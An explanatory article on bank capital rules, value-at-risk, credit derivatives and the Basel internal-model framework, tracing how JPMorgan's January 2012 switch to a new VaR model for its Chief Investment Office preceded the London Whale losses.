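# Banks' internal risk models and the 2012 JPMorgan London Whale losses

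## Bank capital, value-at-risk and credit derivatives

In banking regulation, an internal model is a statistical model that a bank builds and, with its supervisors' permission, uses to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. International rules have allowed large banks to do this since the 1990s. Banks also use such models to enforce limits on their own traders' risk, and one of these models failed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, in 2012. That January, its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, was over its limit on trading risk. The bank replaced the model that measured the risk, and the measured figure fell by half. By the end of March the unit's holdings of credit derivatives had tripled, and by the end of the year they had lost at least $6.2 billion. Rival traders had nicknamed the man behind the largest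 trades the "London Whale", and the whole affair became known by that name.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which interviewed the bank's staff and its regulators. AI developers are now in a similar position to the banks, since they design and score the tests that determine whether their own products count as dangerous.

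### Capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. It owes depositors and bondholders fixed sums, whatever happens to the loans and securities it has bought. The rest of its funding is capital, which comes from shareholders and from profits the bank has kept. Capital instruments generally do not require the bank to pay a specified amount, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introduction to Bank Regulation*, so losses fall on capital first.

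A bank with $100 million of assets and $92 million of deposits and other debts has $8 million of capital. If it loses $5 million on bad loans, it has $95 million of assets left, which is enough to repay everyone. If it loses $9 million, it has only $91 million left and can't repay all of its debts.

Regulators therefore set a minimum, but a flat percentage of assets would have an awkward effect. A bank would need the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, and, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) pointed out, it would then have an incentive to hold the riskier asset. The remedy is to scale each asset up or down by its riskiness before applying the percentage. The scaled total is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). For the bank above, with illustrative weights, the sum might look like this:

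| Asset | Value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | $40m | 0% | $0m |
| Business loans | $50m | 100% | $50m |
| Trading positions | $10m | 300%, from the bank's own model | $30m |
| Total | $100m | | $80m |

If the capital requirement is 8% of RWA, the bank needs $6.4 million of capital and has $8 million. If it then adopts a new model that lowers the risk weight on its trading positions to 150%, RWA fall to $65 million and the requirement falls to $5.2 million, although the bank has sold no assets and raised no money from shareholders. Its $8 million of capital would support $16.7 million of trading positions under the old model and $33.3 million under the new one.

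The bank has a reason to prefer the second model. Capital is a relatively expensive source of funding, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), so a lower requirement cuts the bank's costs. But too little capital makes the bank more likely to fail. In 2012, US regulators prescribed in detail what a model for RWA had to contain, but let each bank develop its own, subject to their approval. The history of the international rules behind this arrangement starts in 1988.

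### Value-at-risk

For trading positions, the main modelled figure was value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. Interpreting a VaR figure requires knowing its confidence level, which sets that share, and its holding period, the time over which the loss is measured. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence is expected to lose more than $95 million on about 5 trading days in 100.

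JPMorgan used a one-day VaR at 95% confidence for its quarterly filings and internal risk limits, and a ten-day VaR at 99% confidence to calculate risk-weighted assets. If daily results are normally distributed and each day is independent of the last, the ten-day figure is about four and a half times the one-day figure for the same positions.

Banks commonly compute VaR by historical simulation. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year, given that day's price moves. It then sorts the results from worst to best and finds the loss at the chosen cut-off. For example, a bank might have results for 264 trading days, of which the four worst are losses of $24 million each, the next nine are losses of $19 million each, and the fourteenth-worst is a loss of $16 million. Five per cent of 264 is 13.2, so at most 13 days can lie beyond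 the cut-off, and the 95% VaR is the fourteenth-worst loss, $16 million.

JPMorgan used a slightly different method. Its lead examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main US supervisor, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank looked back over 264 trading days and averaged the worst 33. The bank's 2011 annual report described this as an "expected tail-loss methodology" that approximated 95% confidence, with larger losses on 12 or 13 days a year. The worst 33 days make up 12.5% of the 264, but on a bell curve their average lies about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, the same place as the cut-off for the worst 5% of days. The two can differ when losses do not follow a bell curve.

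An average of this kind is related to expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a stated cut-off. It differs from plain VaR most visibly when losses on the worst days grow. In the table's second column of figures, the losses on the four worst days of the imaginary year are doubled and everything else is unchanged.

| Measure | Original year | Four worst losses doubled |
|---|---|---|
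| Fourteenth-worst loss (95% VaR) | $16.0m | $16.0m |
| Average of worst 33 days (JPMorgan's method) | $16.1m | $19.0m |
| Average of worst 13 days (expected shortfall past the 95% cut-off) | $20.5m | $27.9m |

Plain VaR marks the point where the worst days' losses begin. It does not measure how large those losses are, so it does not change when they grow. In the last quarter of 2024, JPMorgan twice lost more in a day than the VaR it computes for regulators, according to *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. One loss was 108% of that VaR and the other was 262%.

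VaR also depends on the sample. In its annual report, JPMorgan stated its assumption that past changes in market values represent what may happen next. A quiet year therefore produces a low VaR, no matter how fragile the market has become. VaR can also fall without any change in the portfolio. If the four worst days of the imaginary year drop out of the 264-day window and four calm days replace them, the fourteenth-worst loss falls from $16 million to $13 million.

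Historical simulation also leaves out the cost of exiting a large position. It values the position at market prices, which reflect trades of ordinary size. Someone who holds a large part of a small market cannot sell at those prices, because trying to sell pushes them down. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) reports that at the end of December 2011 the CIO's traders estimated the cost of unwinding 35% of their credit portfolio at up to $516 million. The limit on the CIO's one-day VaR a few days later was $95 million. A manager who watched only the VaR would not have learned how much unwinding could cost.

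### Credit default swaps, indices and tranches

The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. In the simplest kind, the credit default swap, a protection buyer pays a regular premium to a protection seller, who pays out if a named borrower goes bankrupt or fails to pay. Both payments depend on the notional, a face amount that the parties write into the contract but do not exchange. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which owns the main credit indices, sets out the conventions in its *CDS Indices Primer* (2025). With a notional of $10 million and a premium of 1% a year, the buyer pays $100,000 a year. If the borrower defaults and its bonds are worth 40 cents on the dollar, the usual assumption for companies with good credit ratings, the seller owes the missing 60 cents, or $6 million.

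The protection seller is "long" credit risk. Like the owner of a bond, the seller collects income and does well as long as the borrower stays healthy. The protection buyer is "short" credit risk and gains when the borrower's prospects worsen. Neither needs to have lent to the borrower. Amato, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2005, observed that swaps let traders go long without a cash payment and go short more cheaply than they could with corporate bonds. Traders can therefore build up a very large notional position with little money down.

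Traders seldom wait for a default to take a profit or loss. The credit spread, which is the current premium for new protection, changes daily as investors reassess the borrower, and the value of existing contracts changes with it. The short side gains when spreads widen, because protection bought earlier at a lower price becomes more valuable, and the long side gains when they narrow.

A credit index bundles many such swaps into one contract. The CIO's largest positions included indices covering 125 investment-grade companies in North America, 125 in Europe, and 100 North American companies with weaker ratings (the "high yield" index). Every six months the index owner issues a new series with an updated list of companies. The old series continue to trade, but most trading moves to the new one.

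S&P Dow Jones Indices gives an example of a trade in the high-yield index. On 10 November 2020 an investor buys protection on a notional of $10 million, and so goes short. The contract fixes the premium at 5% a year, but protection that day costs only about 3.3%, so the seller compensates the buyer with $761,000 at the start, plus $70,833 for the part of the quarter already passed. In December the buyer pays a quarterly premium of $126,389. By 8 February 2021 the spread has narrowed to about 2.8%, and the buyer must pay $960,000 to close the position, plus $68,056 in premium. The buyer loses $322,611 overall, about $199,000 from the change in price and the rest from premiums, although no company has defaulted and the spread has moved by about half a percentage point. On a notional of $10 billion the same trade would have lost $323 million.

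Notional therefore overstates what a position is likely to lose, but it still gives a sense of scale. Valérian's rule of thumb puts losses on index positions at a few per cent of notional, barring a market catastrophe. The CIO's portfolio reached a net notional of $157 billion in March 2012, and a few per cent of that is several billion dollars.

Tranches divide the losses on an index into layers, and traders can take a position on a single layer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes four tranches, with boundaries at losses of 15%, 25% and 35%, but these vary by index. *LCDX index tranches trade today*, a Risk.net report on an index of corporate loans, gives the first boundary as 5%. Suppose an index covers 100 companies equally and each default destroys 60% of that company's share, or 0.6% of the notional. The seller of protection on the bottom layer, the "equity"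 tranche, pays from the first default. If that layer ends at 15%, the seller of protection on the next layer pays nothing until more than 25 companies have defaulted. The price of that second layer depends heavily on whether companies tend to fail together or one at a time, which is much harder to estimate from a year of data than the average default rate.

A trader who wants to reduce a short position can close it or, because so many related contracts are available, keep it and add a long position in something similar. The two positions offset each other only as far as their prices move together. The Congressional Research Service noted in *JP Morgan Trading Losses* (2012) that the CIO's new trades were not identical to the old ones and so introduced risks of their own. A short position in the high-yield index and a long position in the investment-grade index can both lose money at the same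 time if spreads narrow on weaker companies and widen on stronger ones.

The market for these credit indices was small. Senate investigators counted 14 banks worldwide that traded them. Among US commercial banks, four accounted for more than 90% of credit derivative trading and holdings, with JPMorgan far ahead of the others. A position that looked modest relative to JPMorgan's $2 trillion of assets could be very large for a market with so few potential counterparties.

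### Risk limits

A risk limit is a ceiling that a bank sets on a measure of risk, and exceeding it is a breach. The CIO had five kinds of limit. One applied to VaR. Three applied to estimated losses if credit spreads widened by a hundredth of a percentage point, if they widened by a tenth of their level, and if various hypothetical crises occurred. The fifth, the stop-loss advisory, applied to money already lost over a set period.

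JPMorgan ranked its risk limits by seriousness, and the VaR limit for the whole bank, $125 million in January 2012, was in the top class. The bank's most senior managers were told of any breach, and only the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer together could raise or waive the limit. The bank's written policy required a unit in breach to take "immediate steps" to reduce its exposure, unless the people responsible for the limit granted a one-off exception. Dimon described the rule less strictly to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, saying that a breach was meant to start a conversation and did not automatically freeze or unwind anything.

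VaR can fall, though, even when risk does not. GlobalCapital, in an undated comment titled *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, complained that during the financial crisis firms had lowered their confidence level from 99% to 95% and changed the span of historical data they used. If returns follow a bell curve, the lower confidence level alone reduces VaR by 29%, so traders can hold positions 41% larger without breaching an unchanged limit.

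The effect is much greater for a unit already close to its limit. Suppose the limit is $95 million, the current VaR is $85 million, and each further $1 billion of notional adds $1 million, as one of the CIO's risk officers estimated for purchases of a single index in January 2012. The traders can add another $10 billion. If a new model halves every VaR figure, the existing portfolio measures $42.5 million, each further $1 billion adds only $0.5 million, and the traders can add $105 billion. To keep the same ceiling on positions, the bank would have to cut the limit to $47.5 million when it changed the model, but JPMorgan left the CIO's limit at $95 million when it changed its own.

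## 1988 to 2011: how the Basel rules let banks compute their own capital

National authorities write the capital rules for their own banks, but since 1988 most have started from international standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Its standards have no legal force until countries adopt them, which can take years.

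### Fixed weights

The first standard, the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), left banks almost nothing to estimate. The Committee assigned assets one of five risk weights, from 0% to 100%. The main weights depended on the type of borrower and on whether its country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Committee asked banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half of that capital had to be shareholders' equity and published retained profits.

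| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100m of lending |
|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | none |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6m |
| Household, with a mortgage on its home | 50% | $4m |
| Private company | 100% | $8m |

The Committee admitted to "some broad-brush judgements". A loan to the safest company in a country required the same capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. A two-year loan to a bank in Singapore required five times as much capital as the same loan to a bank in Turkey, because only Turkey was in the OECD.

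Banks could also adapt their lending to the weights. One contribution to a *Panel Discussion* about the later rules cited evidence that banks had moved from business loans into mortgages. The weights treated a mortgage as half as risky as a business loan, but the actual risk was more than half.

The 1988 accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay. It had no general requirement for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, and this gap grew as banks traded more. Actively traded instruments rose from 1.3% of the assets of the largest US commercial banks in 1979 to 13.2% in 1994, according to the Chicago Fed's *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996). In 1995 a bet on Japanese share prices brought down Barings, a British bank.

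### The case for banks' own models

In April 1993 the Committee made its first proposal for market risk, a standardised approach that again gave each class of asset a fixed percentage. Banks asked to use the models they already ran for their own purposes instead. The Committee agreed in a second proposal in April 1995, and in January 1996 it issued the final version, the Market Risk Amendment.

The banks' main argument was that they knew their own positions best. US regulators accepted this argument in their final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Federal Register, 1996), agreeing that a bank with large trading positions could measure its risk most accurately by running detailed information about its portfolio through its own model. The Chicago Fed added that regulators could not acquire the same knowledge at a reasonable cost. It considered the large banks' models far superior to the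 crude classes of the standardised approach.

A second argument was that fixed percentages still gave a bank a reason to pick the riskiest assets in each class. If the capital requirement instead follows measured risk, a bank that reduces or spreads its risk needs less capital. In *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), both vice presidents at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected such requirements to match banks' true risks more closely and to change as those risks changed.

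Spreading risk could greatly reduce a bank's VaR, depending on how closely the bank assumed its risks moved together. BankAmerica's average one-day VaR in 1996 was $42 million if its broad categories of risk, such as interest rates and share prices, all moved together, and $18 million, or 57% less, if they were uncorrelated. The Committee had first planned to make banks add up the categories as though they moved together. After banks objected, it let them use correlations observed in past data if the supervisor found the method sound.

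The United States went further than the Committee required. The Amendment let banks choose between an internal model and the standardised approach, but the US agencies dropped the standardised approach for general market movements. Any bank whose trading positions reached $1 billion or 10% of its assets had to use its own model. Hendricks and Hirtle counted 17 commercial banks above the threshold at the end of 1996, which together held nearly 98% of all US commercial banks' trading positions.

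### The 1996 formula

The Amendment left the choice of model to the bank but fixed how the bank had to turn the model's output into a capital requirement. The calculation had four steps:

1. Each day, the bank computes its VaR at 99% confidence over ten trading days, using at least a year of past prices. It may compute a one-day figure and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16.
2. It averages this VaR over the previous 60 business days and multiplies the average by at least 3.
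3. It compares the result with the previous day's VaR. The higher of the two is the capital requirement for market risk.
4. It multiplies the requirement by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the product to its other RWA.

J.P. Morgan, which merged with Chase Manhattan in 2000 to form today's bank, reported an average one-day VaR of $21 million at 95% confidence in 1996. If trading results follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a ten-day, 99% VaR of about $94 million. Tripling this gives a capital requirement of $282 million, equivalent to $3.5 billion of RWA. The previous day's VaR would raise the requirement only if it were more than three times the average, which Hendricks and Hirtle thought would rarely happen.

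Banks disliked the multiplier more than anything else in the Amendment. Many told the US agencies that it should be 1, arguing that a good model needed no correction. The Committee replied in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) that capital had to cover losses that built up over much longer than ten days. It also listed weaknesses it expected in any model. Large price moves happen more often than a bell curve implies, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models usually use end-of-day positions, so they miss risks taken during the day, and they rely on simplified valuations of complex contracts such as options.

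Even a perfect model would have needed a multiplier above 1. Hendricks and Hirtle pointed out that a bank expects to lose more than its ten-day, 99% VaR in one ten-day period out of 100, or about once every four years. With a multiplier of 1, each such loss would wipe out all the capital the bank held for market risk. Supervisors could instead have asked for a VaR at 99.999% confidence, but losses that large are too rare for anyone to have checked the figure. Hendricks and Hirtle preferred the multiplier because it did not imply such precision.

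The requirement to use at least one year of past prices was also a compromise. A short history might cover only calm days, and the Basle Committee recognised that estimates based on a long one would respond slowly when markets changed.

The Committee initially wanted a stronger check on specific risk, which is the risk that a single security loses value because of something about its issuer, such as a default. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this risk for bonds, so the Committee ruled that a modelled requirement for it could not fall below half of the standardised one. It removed this floor in 1997, less than two years later, and applied a multiplier of 4 to modelled specific risk until practice improved. US regulators followed with an interim rule and made the change final in the Federal Register (1999).

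### Backtesting

The multiplier could also rise if a bank's model performed badly. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) has banks compare each day's trading result with the previous evening's one-day 99% VaR. Every quarter, they count the exceptions, or days when the loss exceeded the VaR, over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days). An accurate model should produce two or three.

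| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone, the increase normally applied unless the bank showed that its model was sound. An increase made more sense if the bank had miscalculated volatility, for example by dividing by the wrong number, than if markets had suddenly become turbulent. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

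Suppose a bank begins a year with no exceptions on its record, and its ten-day VaR averages $100 million throughout. It has two exceptions in the first quarter, three in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth.

| End of quarter | Exceptions in past twelve months | Multiplier | Capital requirement | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3.00 | $300m | $3.75bn |
| Second | 5 | 3.40 | $340m | $4.25bn |
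| Third | 7 | 3.65 | $365m | $4.56bn |
| Fourth | 10 | 4.00 | $400m | $5.00bn |

If the next quarter passes without an exception, the first two drop out of the count. The bank then has eight and returns to the yellow zone, with a multiplier of 3.75.

The Committee knew the test was weak. A model whose VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99% still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. If returns follow a bell curve, that model understates VaR by about 12%. A lower threshold would catch more such models but would also penalize more banks whose models were accurate. The Committee introduced the yellow zone because no single threshold avoided both errors.

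Larger understatements show up sooner. If daily results follow a bell curve and a model's VaR is half the true figure, losses exceed it on about 12% of days, so the tenth exception comes after roughly 82 trading days, or four months. The penalty is also too small for an error of this size. If the true average VaR is $100 million, an accurate model requires $300 million of capital. The faulty model's VaR is $50 million, so even the maximum multiplier of 4 requires only $200 million. The multiplier can offset an understatement of at most 25%. For larger errors, supervisors had to rely on their power to order repairs or stop the bank from using the model for capital.

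The count also covered the bank's trading as a whole, so good results elsewhere could hide a faulty model in one unit. The Basle Committee recommended backtesting individual units separately as extra evidence, but did not tie the multiplier to the results.

### Precommitment

Some economists in the Federal Reserve System thought the Amendment still relied too much on supervisors checking models. The Chicago Fed warned in 1996 that banks might develop two sets of models, one based on the latest research to guide their own decisions and another designed to meet the regulator's conditions and produce the lowest possible capital requirement. A supervisor had essentially no way to verify that the VaR it received was the one that managers used. In 2013 Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation of JPMorgan's losses, wrote to regulators asking them to assess whether banks should keep using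 one set of VaR models for capital and another for managing risk.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, had proposed an alternative called precommitment. The Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on it in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), a Federal Register notice. A bank would name the most its trading could lose over the coming period, perhaps three or six months, and hold that amount as capital. It could choose any figure and use any model. If its losses exceeded the figure, it would face a penalty that grew with the excess. The penalty could be a fine, a higher capital requirement or a restriction on trading. The Board also considered publishing the commitments, so that investors would notice when a bank broke one.

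The size of the penalty would determine how cautious banks were. Suppose capital costs a bank 1.25% a quarter more than borrowed money, so raising its commitment by $1 million costs $12,500. If the fine is $1.25 for each dollar of losses above the commitment, the extra $1 million saves the bank up to $1.25 million in fines, but only in a quarter when losses exceed the commitment. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected saving is also $12,500, and the bank has no reason to commit more. Doubling the fine would lead the bank to raise its commitment until it expected losses to exceed it in only one quarter out of 200.

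In this scheme a bank is penalized if it underestimates its risk, and if it overestimates, it holds expensive capital it does not need. The Board also saw an advantage in the fact that a bank choosing its commitment would have to consider its risk limits and its managers' discipline as well as its model. Once losses exceed a forecast, their final size depends heavily on how quickly managers cut positions, which VaR does not measure.

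The scheme's weaknesses lay in its penalty, a fine that would arrive just after the bank had lost a lot of money. Supervisors might waive it to avoid making things worse, and banks that expected a waiver would commit too little capital. A nearly insolvent bank would have little to fear from a fine and might gamble on a recovery, so the proposal's supporters wanted to admit only well-capitalised banks. In *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) studied the related incentives that arise when banks pay a fixed rate for deposit insurance whatever risks they take. A group of New York banks ran a pilot, but regulators never adopted the scheme and kept the 1996 formula.

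### Credit risk under Basel II

In 2004 the Committee completed Basel II, which let banks use their own estimates for lending as well as trading. Banks could choose a standardised approach, in which a company's risk weight depended on its credit rating from an outside agency, or an "internal ratings-based" approach. In the simpler version of the internal approach, the bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and supervisors supplied the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated the loss given default (the share of the debt it would fail to recover) and the amount the borrower would owe when it defaulted.

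The bank did not choose the model itself, as it did for market risk. It put its estimates into a formula that the Committee had written. For loans to companies, the capital requirement per dollar lent is

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × A

where PD is the probability of default and LGD the loss given default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G its inverse. R represents how far borrowers tend to default together, and the Committee set it between 12% and 24%, with higher values for safer borrowers. A is an adjustment for the length of the loan.

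For example, a bank might hold loans with a default probability of 1%, a loss given default of 45% and two and a half years to run. The formula first converts the 1% into 14.0%, the default rate for a year so bad that it should occur once in a thousand years. At a loss of 45% on each default, the bank would lose 6.3% of its lending. The formula then subtracts the average yearly loss of 0.45%, which the bank should cover from interest income and reserves. Finally, it multiplies the remaining 5.9% by 1.26 to adjust for the length of the loans, which gives a capital requirement of 7.4%.

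| Estimates for $100m of company loans | Risk weight | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 accord, no estimates | 100% | $8.0m |
| Default probability 1%, loss given default 45% | 92% | $7.4m |
| Default probability 0.5%, loss given default 45% | 70% | $5.6m |
| Default probability 1%, loss given default 22.5% | 46% | $3.7m |

These figures exclude the general 6% increase that the Committee applied to RWA calculated under this approach. Halving the estimated default probability cuts the requirement by a quarter, and halving the estimated loss given default cuts it by half.

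Estimates of default probability are much harder to check than VaR. A trading model's forecast can be compared with the actual result every day. A bank with 200 similar borrowers expects two defaults a year if the default probability is 1% and one if it is 0.5%, so it may take many years to tell which is right. The Committee asked for at least five years of default data. It also set a temporary floor on each bank's total capital requirement, starting at 95% of the level under the 1988 rules and falling to 90%, then 80%.

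The OCC, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies jointly proposed in *Risk-based capital* to require the internal ratings-based approach for some banks and to permit it for others that qualified. They also proposed to let banks model operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits.

### The financial crisis and Basel 2.5

The trading rules failed before most of the new lending rules had taken effect. From mid-2007 banks lost heavily on securities and derivatives linked to mortgages and other debts, and many of these positions were in their trading books. The Committee concluded in 2009 that most banks' trading losses had been significantly higher than the minimum capital the rules required for market risk.

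The one-year history was part of the reason. In early 2007 it contained mostly calm days, so VaR was low while banks were building up their positions. VaR rose after the losses began, and capital requirements rose with it when banks could least afford them. The ten-day horizon was also too short, because the markets for some securities closed for months and banks could not sell. Many positions lost value through downgrades and wider credit spreads, without any default.

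The 1996 rules had also made it attractive to hold debt in the trading book. As Hendricks and Hirtle noted in 1997, a corporate bond with a good credit rating needed capital of 8% of its value under the 1988 rules. In the trading book, it needed 1.6% for specific risk under the standardised approach, plus whatever the bank's VaR model added for general market movements.

In July 2009 the Committee issued a package of corrections, known as Basel 2.5, that kept the VaR formula and added three modelled amounts.

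| Measure | Horizon and confidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 10 days, 99% | Price moves like those of the recent past |
| Stressed VaR | 10 days, 99% | The same positions, with prices from a year of severe stress |
| Incremental risk charge | 1 year, 99.9% | Defaults and rating changes on bonds and single-company credit default swaps |
| Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM) | 1 year, 99.9% | All price risks of credit tranches and the positions that hedge them |

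Stressed VaR was the most direct response to the problem of calm years. The bank had to calculate VaR for its current portfolio using data from a twelve-month period in which that portfolio would have lost heavily, such as 2008, and multiply the average by at least 3, as with ordinary VaR. If a portfolio had an ordinary VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million, the requirement rose from $300 million to $1.05 billion. A calm spell could still reduce ordinary VaR without changing stressed VaR.

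The CRM applied to the correlation trading portfolio, the regulators' term for tranches on credit indices and the index and single-company swaps that banks use to hedge them. The model had to estimate the portfolio's combined losses in a very bad year from sources including multiple defaults, wider spreads, changes in the correlations that tranche prices imply, and hedges that stop working. JPMorgan's head of quantitative research described the CRM to Senate investigators as the amount a portfolio could lose in a worst-case year, though he gave the confidence level as 99%. Banks also had to run separate stress tests on these portfolios, and the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019) kept that requirement.

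Because so much of the CRM depended on the bank's own assumptions, the Committee added a floor in 2010. The modelled figure could not fall below 8% of the standardised requirement for the same positions. A bank's model could still reduce the requirement by up to 92%, whereas the 1996 floor for specific risk had allowed a reduction of only half.

US regulators proposed their version in January 2011, in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2011). One aim was to stop capital requirements from falling in good times and rising in bad ones. They published the final rule in the Federal Register (2012) in August 2012, and it took effect in January 2013. According to Levin's letter, JPMorgan began sending CRM results to its divisions in 2011, before the rule took effect, because CRM would be an important part of their RWA.

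### US safeguards in 2011

A bank needed its supervisor's approval before it could use a model to calculate its capital requirement. For JPMorgan's main bank, the supervisor was the OCC. The 1996 rule also required the bank to have a risk control unit that was independent of the traders and reported directly to senior management, and an independent review of its risk measurement at least once a year. The reviewers had to check the data, the assumptions about volatility and correlation, and the process for approving models.

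The bank also had to use the model in its daily management, and supervisors planned to start from the bank's internal reviews when they assessed the model. Hendricks and Hirtle hoped that daily use would give managers their own reason to want accurate figures. This argument is plausible for the managers of a whole bank but weaker for a unit close to its risk limit, which can take larger positions if the model's risk estimate is lower.

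The approval requirement applied to models used to calculate capital. In the 1996 rule, the agencies expressly set no parameters for models that banks used only for internal risk management, such as those used for risk limits. The OCC issued general advice on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced it with much fuller guidance, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve, that covered a bank's models whatever their purpose.

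SR 11-7 defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rely on incorrect or misused model results. A model can contain an error, or people can use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. Under the guidance, banks should examine a model's theory and data before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and compare its forecasts with what happened. People who neither built the model nor stand to gain from its results should do most of this work, or at least review it critically. Banks should also validate material changes to a model.

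The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which it describes as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends partly on the challengers' incentives, which are better when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay rewards good criticism. They also need enough technical skill to find faults and enough authority, with support from senior managers, to get them fixed. Examiners could criticise a bank that fell short of the guidance, but the guidance did not require the bank to get the OCC's approval before changing a model it used only for its own limits.

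## January 2012: the new value-at-risk model and its approval

At the start of 2012 JPMorgan limited one-day VaR to $95 million for the CIO and $125 million for the whole bank. The CIO's credit traders in London were adding to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, their book of credit derivatives, and its VaR was rising. From 16 January the CIO was over its limit and had pushed the whole bank over its own. Two weeks later the bank adopted a new VaR model for the portfolio, and the breach ended.

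### Two weeks over the limit

Bank policy called for the CIO to cut its exposure, but staff named the new model as the main remedy in emails that Senate investigators later collected. On 20 January senior managers received a notice that the bank had been over its limit for four days in a row. The notice included a forecast, based on positions from two days earlier, that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. That implies a VaR of about $102 million under the old model.

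The bank's own validators, the Model Review Group, had not yet approved the new model, so risk staff asked for a higher VaR limit in the meantime. On 23 January Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied to the request, "I approve." According to JPMorgan Chase's July 2012 slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, the bank raised the limit expecting the new model to produce a lower VaR.

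| January 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 16 | The bank goes over its $125m limit, mainly because of the CIO |
| Friday 20 | Senior managers learn that the new model should cut the CIO's VaR by 44% |
| Monday 23 | Dimon and Hogan raise the bank's limit to $140m until 31 January |
| Friday 27 | The CIO's VaR reaches $132m under the old model |
| Monday 30 | The Model Review Group approves the new model, and the CIO's VaR becomes $66m |

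The temporary increase in the VaR limit broke no rule. Such an exception normally gives traders time to reduce their positions, but these traders kept adding to theirs. Under the old model, the CIO's VaR rose by about 30% in the seven trading days after 18 January. By 27 January, the unit's VaR alone exceeded the limit that had applied to the entire bank at the start of the month.

The OCC received routine notices of the breach and of the coming model change, and did not intervene.

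### The analyst and the new model

The CIO had been working on a new model since 2011, both because of the coming switch to the Basel 2.5 capital rules and because the head of the London credit traders thought the old model overstated the portfolio's risk.

The CIO could have used the VaR model that JPMorgan's investment bank had for its own credit derivatives. But the investment bank held many custom-made swaps, and its model represented each one as a mixture of indices and single companies. The CIO held mostly standard indices and tranches, which had market prices, and it thought using those prices directly would be more accurate. The Model Review Group agreed. The technical argument was reasonable, and nothing that came out later refuted it.

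JPMorgan gave the job of building the new VaR model to a quantitative analyst in London who reported to the traders. The analyst was an experienced mathematician but had never built a VaR model, and had asked for more help than the bank provided. These details come from the January 2013 report by a task force of JPMorgan managers that investigated the losses.

The analyst, who worked for the trading side, also ran the model once it was in use, and so produced the figure that determined how much the traders could hold. The CIO had its own risk managers, but the Task Force found them too passive. They saw themselves as consumers of the model's results, with no responsibility for how it was built or operated.

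SR 11-7, by then nine months old, called for people independent of the model to do most of the checking. For the CIO's model, the only such people were in the Model Review Group.

### What the review left out

The Model Review Group examined the new model's mathematics, but its checks on the accuracy of the model's results were much weaker.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group asked for only limited backtesting of the new model and did not analyse the results closely. A longer test would have helped show whether the model understated risk. If daily gains and losses are normally distributed around zero, losses exceed an accurate 95% VaR on 5% of days and a VaR half that size on about 20.5% of days.

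| Trading days tested | Exceptions expected if the VaR is accurate | Exceptions expected if it is half the correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 12.3 |
| 264 | 13.2 | 54.1 |

With 30 days of data, a model that reported half the true VaR would have about an 11% chance of producing three or fewer exceptions, an unremarkable number. With a full year of data, it would have been very unlikely to pass. The backtest would also have had to use the spreadsheets that the CIO later used for its daily figures, because testing the formulas as written would miss mistakes made in copying them into the spreadsheets.

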